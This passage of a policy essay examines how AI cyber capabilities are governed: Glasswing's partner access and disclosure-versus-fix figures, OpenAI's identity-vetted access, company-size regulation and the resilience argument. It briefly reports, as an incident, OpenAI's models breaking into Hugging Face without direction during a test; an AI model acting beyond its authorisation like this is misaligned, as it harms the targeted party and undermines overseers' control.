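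By June, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that these were based in more than 15 countries and included power, water, telecoms and healthcare providers, which had been scarce in the first group. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

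A rule about users handles dual use better than a capability threshold alone, because it gives the ability to a bank's security team while withholding it from a burglar. But a private company decided who counted as a defender. The first group given access was mostly big technology companies, and a water company had to wait two months, even though an attacker might have found it a much easier target than Google.

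#### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic publishes running totals for the part of the work on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports the totals as of 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates reported by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
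| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Marked in the public ledger as disclosed | 5,087 |
| Marked in the public ledger as fixed | 217 |

The security company VulnCheck is very critical of these results. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. It also counts 1,654 duplicates, almost eight times the total number of fixes. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) makes the same contrast in its headline.

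Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 candidates is a bit unfair, since most of the candidates hadn't been checked yet. About 4% of the 5,087 disclosed flaws had been fixed, which is still very low, but many of those disclosures were recent. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger showed only 2,096 disclosed flaws in early September. The ledger may also be slow to record repairs, because Anthropic hadn't updated it between May and September.

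A larger problem with the figures is that the public ledger omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*. Firefox's developers alone made 423 security fixes in April, nearly twice the ledger's total for seven months. So the ledger is weak evidence of how much the big partners gained. It is better evidence about open-source projects with few staff, and its results for them are bad.

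Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check the findings. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, and that people had reviewed about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if the models found no more. The new service, OSS Scanner, offers free scans to projects that opt in. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking onto the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer program, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports they received didn't describe security flaws.

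Anthropic could still have been right not to release Mythos Preview to everyone in April, because slow repairs are a reason to give defenders a longer head start. They also show that exclusive access is useful only to the extent that people make repairs while it lasts.

### Checking identities and sorting requests

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity to use OpenAI's models for more security work, and companies can apply for whole teams. In April, OpenAI also gave vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of people, whereas Glasswing began with a few dozen chosen organisations.

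This is much fairer to a lone researcher or a small company, but it makes the vetting weaker. An identity check can't show what someone will do next. It deters misuse mostly by making people easier to trace, which works on an employee with a reputation to lose but not on a criminal with stolen documents.

Anthropic also moved towards broader access in October, when it merged Glasswing with a separate verification programme to create three tiers, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

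Claude Fable 5 needed a different method because anyone could use it. When its safeguards routed a request to a weaker model, the user still got an answer, so a false alarm hurt an honest user less than a refusal would have. Rerouting also hindered a dishonest user less, since the weaker model might be good enough for part of an attack.

All of these programmes address misuse by people. They would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's models acted without anyone's direction during a test. The user was OpenAI itself, which any list of trusted users would have included.

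### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to the companies that develop it. They suggest covering companies whose annual spending on AI research and development exceeds a threshold, perhaps $1 billion. Banking law similarly imposes extra duties on the largest banks without a separate rule for each loan.

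They argue that compute thresholds are weak now that developers rely so much on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Rules about uses, by contrast, can burden every hospital, school and shop that adopts AI. In their view, a rule about a few large developers avoids both problems.

A company is also responsible for many risks that aren't specific to any one model. It decides how well to protect its model weights, whether its staff can report dangers safely, and how to use its unreleased models. A duty on OpenAI as a company could cover the Hugging Face break-in, for example, whatever the size of the models and whether or not they were on sale.

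Current laws use company size mostly to narrow the group of developers that a compute threshold covers. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only these companies have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act originally defined large developers by whether they had spent more than $100 million on training compute, but later amendments replaced this with a revenue test like California's.

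Because SB 53 requires both conditions, a rich developer that became efficient enough to keep all of its models below 10²⁶ FLOP would escape the law, however dangerous those models were. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would still cover that developer.

Revenue can also be a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build superintelligent AI safely, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything. A revenue test would exempt such a company, while a test based on research spending could include it. Revenue does have the advantage of appearing in audited accounts, and it shows whether a company can afford to comply.

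A size test makes sense only if dangerous systems can be built only by companies that spend heavily. That assumption is reasonable for the first model to reach a new level of ability, but much less so a year or two later, after training methods have improved and small companies have learned from big ones. The drug-discovery software came from a small firm that no plausible spending threshold would cover. Company-based rules are therefore most useful against dangers that appear first at the frontier, and other rules are needed for the companies that catch up later.

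### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most of this effort is misdirected. They oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI. Their examples include export controls, licences to build models, bans on open weights, and attempts to remove dual-use skills from models.

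They begin with the difficulty of recognising harm from inside a model. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password might use AI to read social media profiles, pick a target and write a persuasive email. No single step is malicious, and the model that writes the email has no information showing whether it is for marketing or fraud, because that information is in the criminal's own software. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

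They also argue that nonproliferation isn't feasible. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, rich organisations can afford the training, and costs keep falling. To enforce it, governments would need unprecedented international cooperation at first and increasingly harsh measures later.

They also think trying to keep AI scarce would make society more fragile. If a few companies supply every model, a flaw in one model can affect all the products built on it, much as computer worms spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Few outsiders could study the models' safety. And a society that relied on scarcity would be badly prepared if someone leaked the weights.

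Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences downstream, where attacks do their damage. They would use spam filters, browser warnings and staff training against the fraudulent email, and controls on dangerous materials and equipment against biological weapons. They also want defenders to have strong AI, and cite Google's use of language models to find flaws in open-source software. They call this approach resilience, meaning a society's ability to take shocks and keep working.

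The *Bulletin*'s account of nerve agents supports them, since controls on ingredients appear to have stopped amateurs when controls on information about chemistry could not. VulnCheck's figures also give them some support, since it knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic this year.

#### When attacks outrun defence

Their claim that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders is weaker. Defenders have to find a flaw, confirm it, write a fix and get people to install it. Judging by the Glasswing ledger, AI has sped up the first step much more than the others.

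An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose an attacker and a defender start looking for the same flaw on the same day.

1. Without AI, each needs 60 days to find it. The attacker then takes 30 days to build an attack, and the defender takes 60 days to repair the software everywhere. The attacker is ready on day 90 and the defender on day 120, so the software is exposed for 30 days.
2. With AI, each finds the flaw in one day. The attacker builds the attack in one more day, but the repair still takes 60. The attacker is ready on day 2 and the defender on day 61, so the software is exposed for 59 days.

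AI helps both sides here, and the defender finishes in half the time, but the dangerous period nearly doubles. A head start of 59 days would eliminate that period. This is the best argument for Glasswing, and also an argument for resilience, because restricting access helps only if defenders use the time to make repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the benefits of investing in faster repairs would last longer than any head start.

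For an engineered pandemic, the downstream defences are much slower. People can spread an infection for weeks before anyone identifies it, and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Narayanan and Kapoor would stop attackers earlier, when the attackers try to buy materials. That is sensible, but the barrier gets weaker as equipment for making DNA gets cheaper and more of it is privately owned. Because this physical barrier might fail, there is a reason to keep a restriction on the model as well, even if some people can get around it.

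They also limit their argument, which excludes military AI and assumes that AI remains a tool people can control. They accept that making powerful AI widely available could make a superintelligence harder to contain, which someone who thinks superintelligence is close will find a very large concession. They advise governments to widen access cautiously and be ready to change course.

### After a developer publishes the weights

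All the arrangements for purpose and user described here rely on a company that sits between the model and the person using it, but once the weights are published, people can use the model without going through that company.

A law about purpose would still apply to downloaded models. The chemical weapons treaty requires its members to make prohibited conduct a crime for individuals, and a government could likewise prosecute somebody who used a downloaded model to plan an attack. But people who run their own copy don't declare what they use it for, and nobody else keeps logs, so governments would mostly enforce the law after the harm was done.

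Staged access to a model ends once anyone can download it, because people who failed the vetting can run copies too. Governments could partly replace staged access by making cloud companies check their customers, since the largest open models need more chips than most people own. These checks wouldn't cover smaller models on private computers, or cloud companies in countries with other rules.

Regulating the developer works until the model is released. A government can require a large company to test a model before publishing it, and to keep it closed if the results are bad. Once the model is published, the person who removes its refusals may be a hobbyist with no revenue and almost no research budget, too small for any size threshold to cover.

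Resilience depends least on who has the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor treat a release as one of the shocks a society should prepare for, and they generally favour open models because defenders and safety researchers can use them freely. However, publication gives attackers and defenders the same model on the same day. In the invented example, the defender loses its head start, and the software stays exposed for all 59 days.
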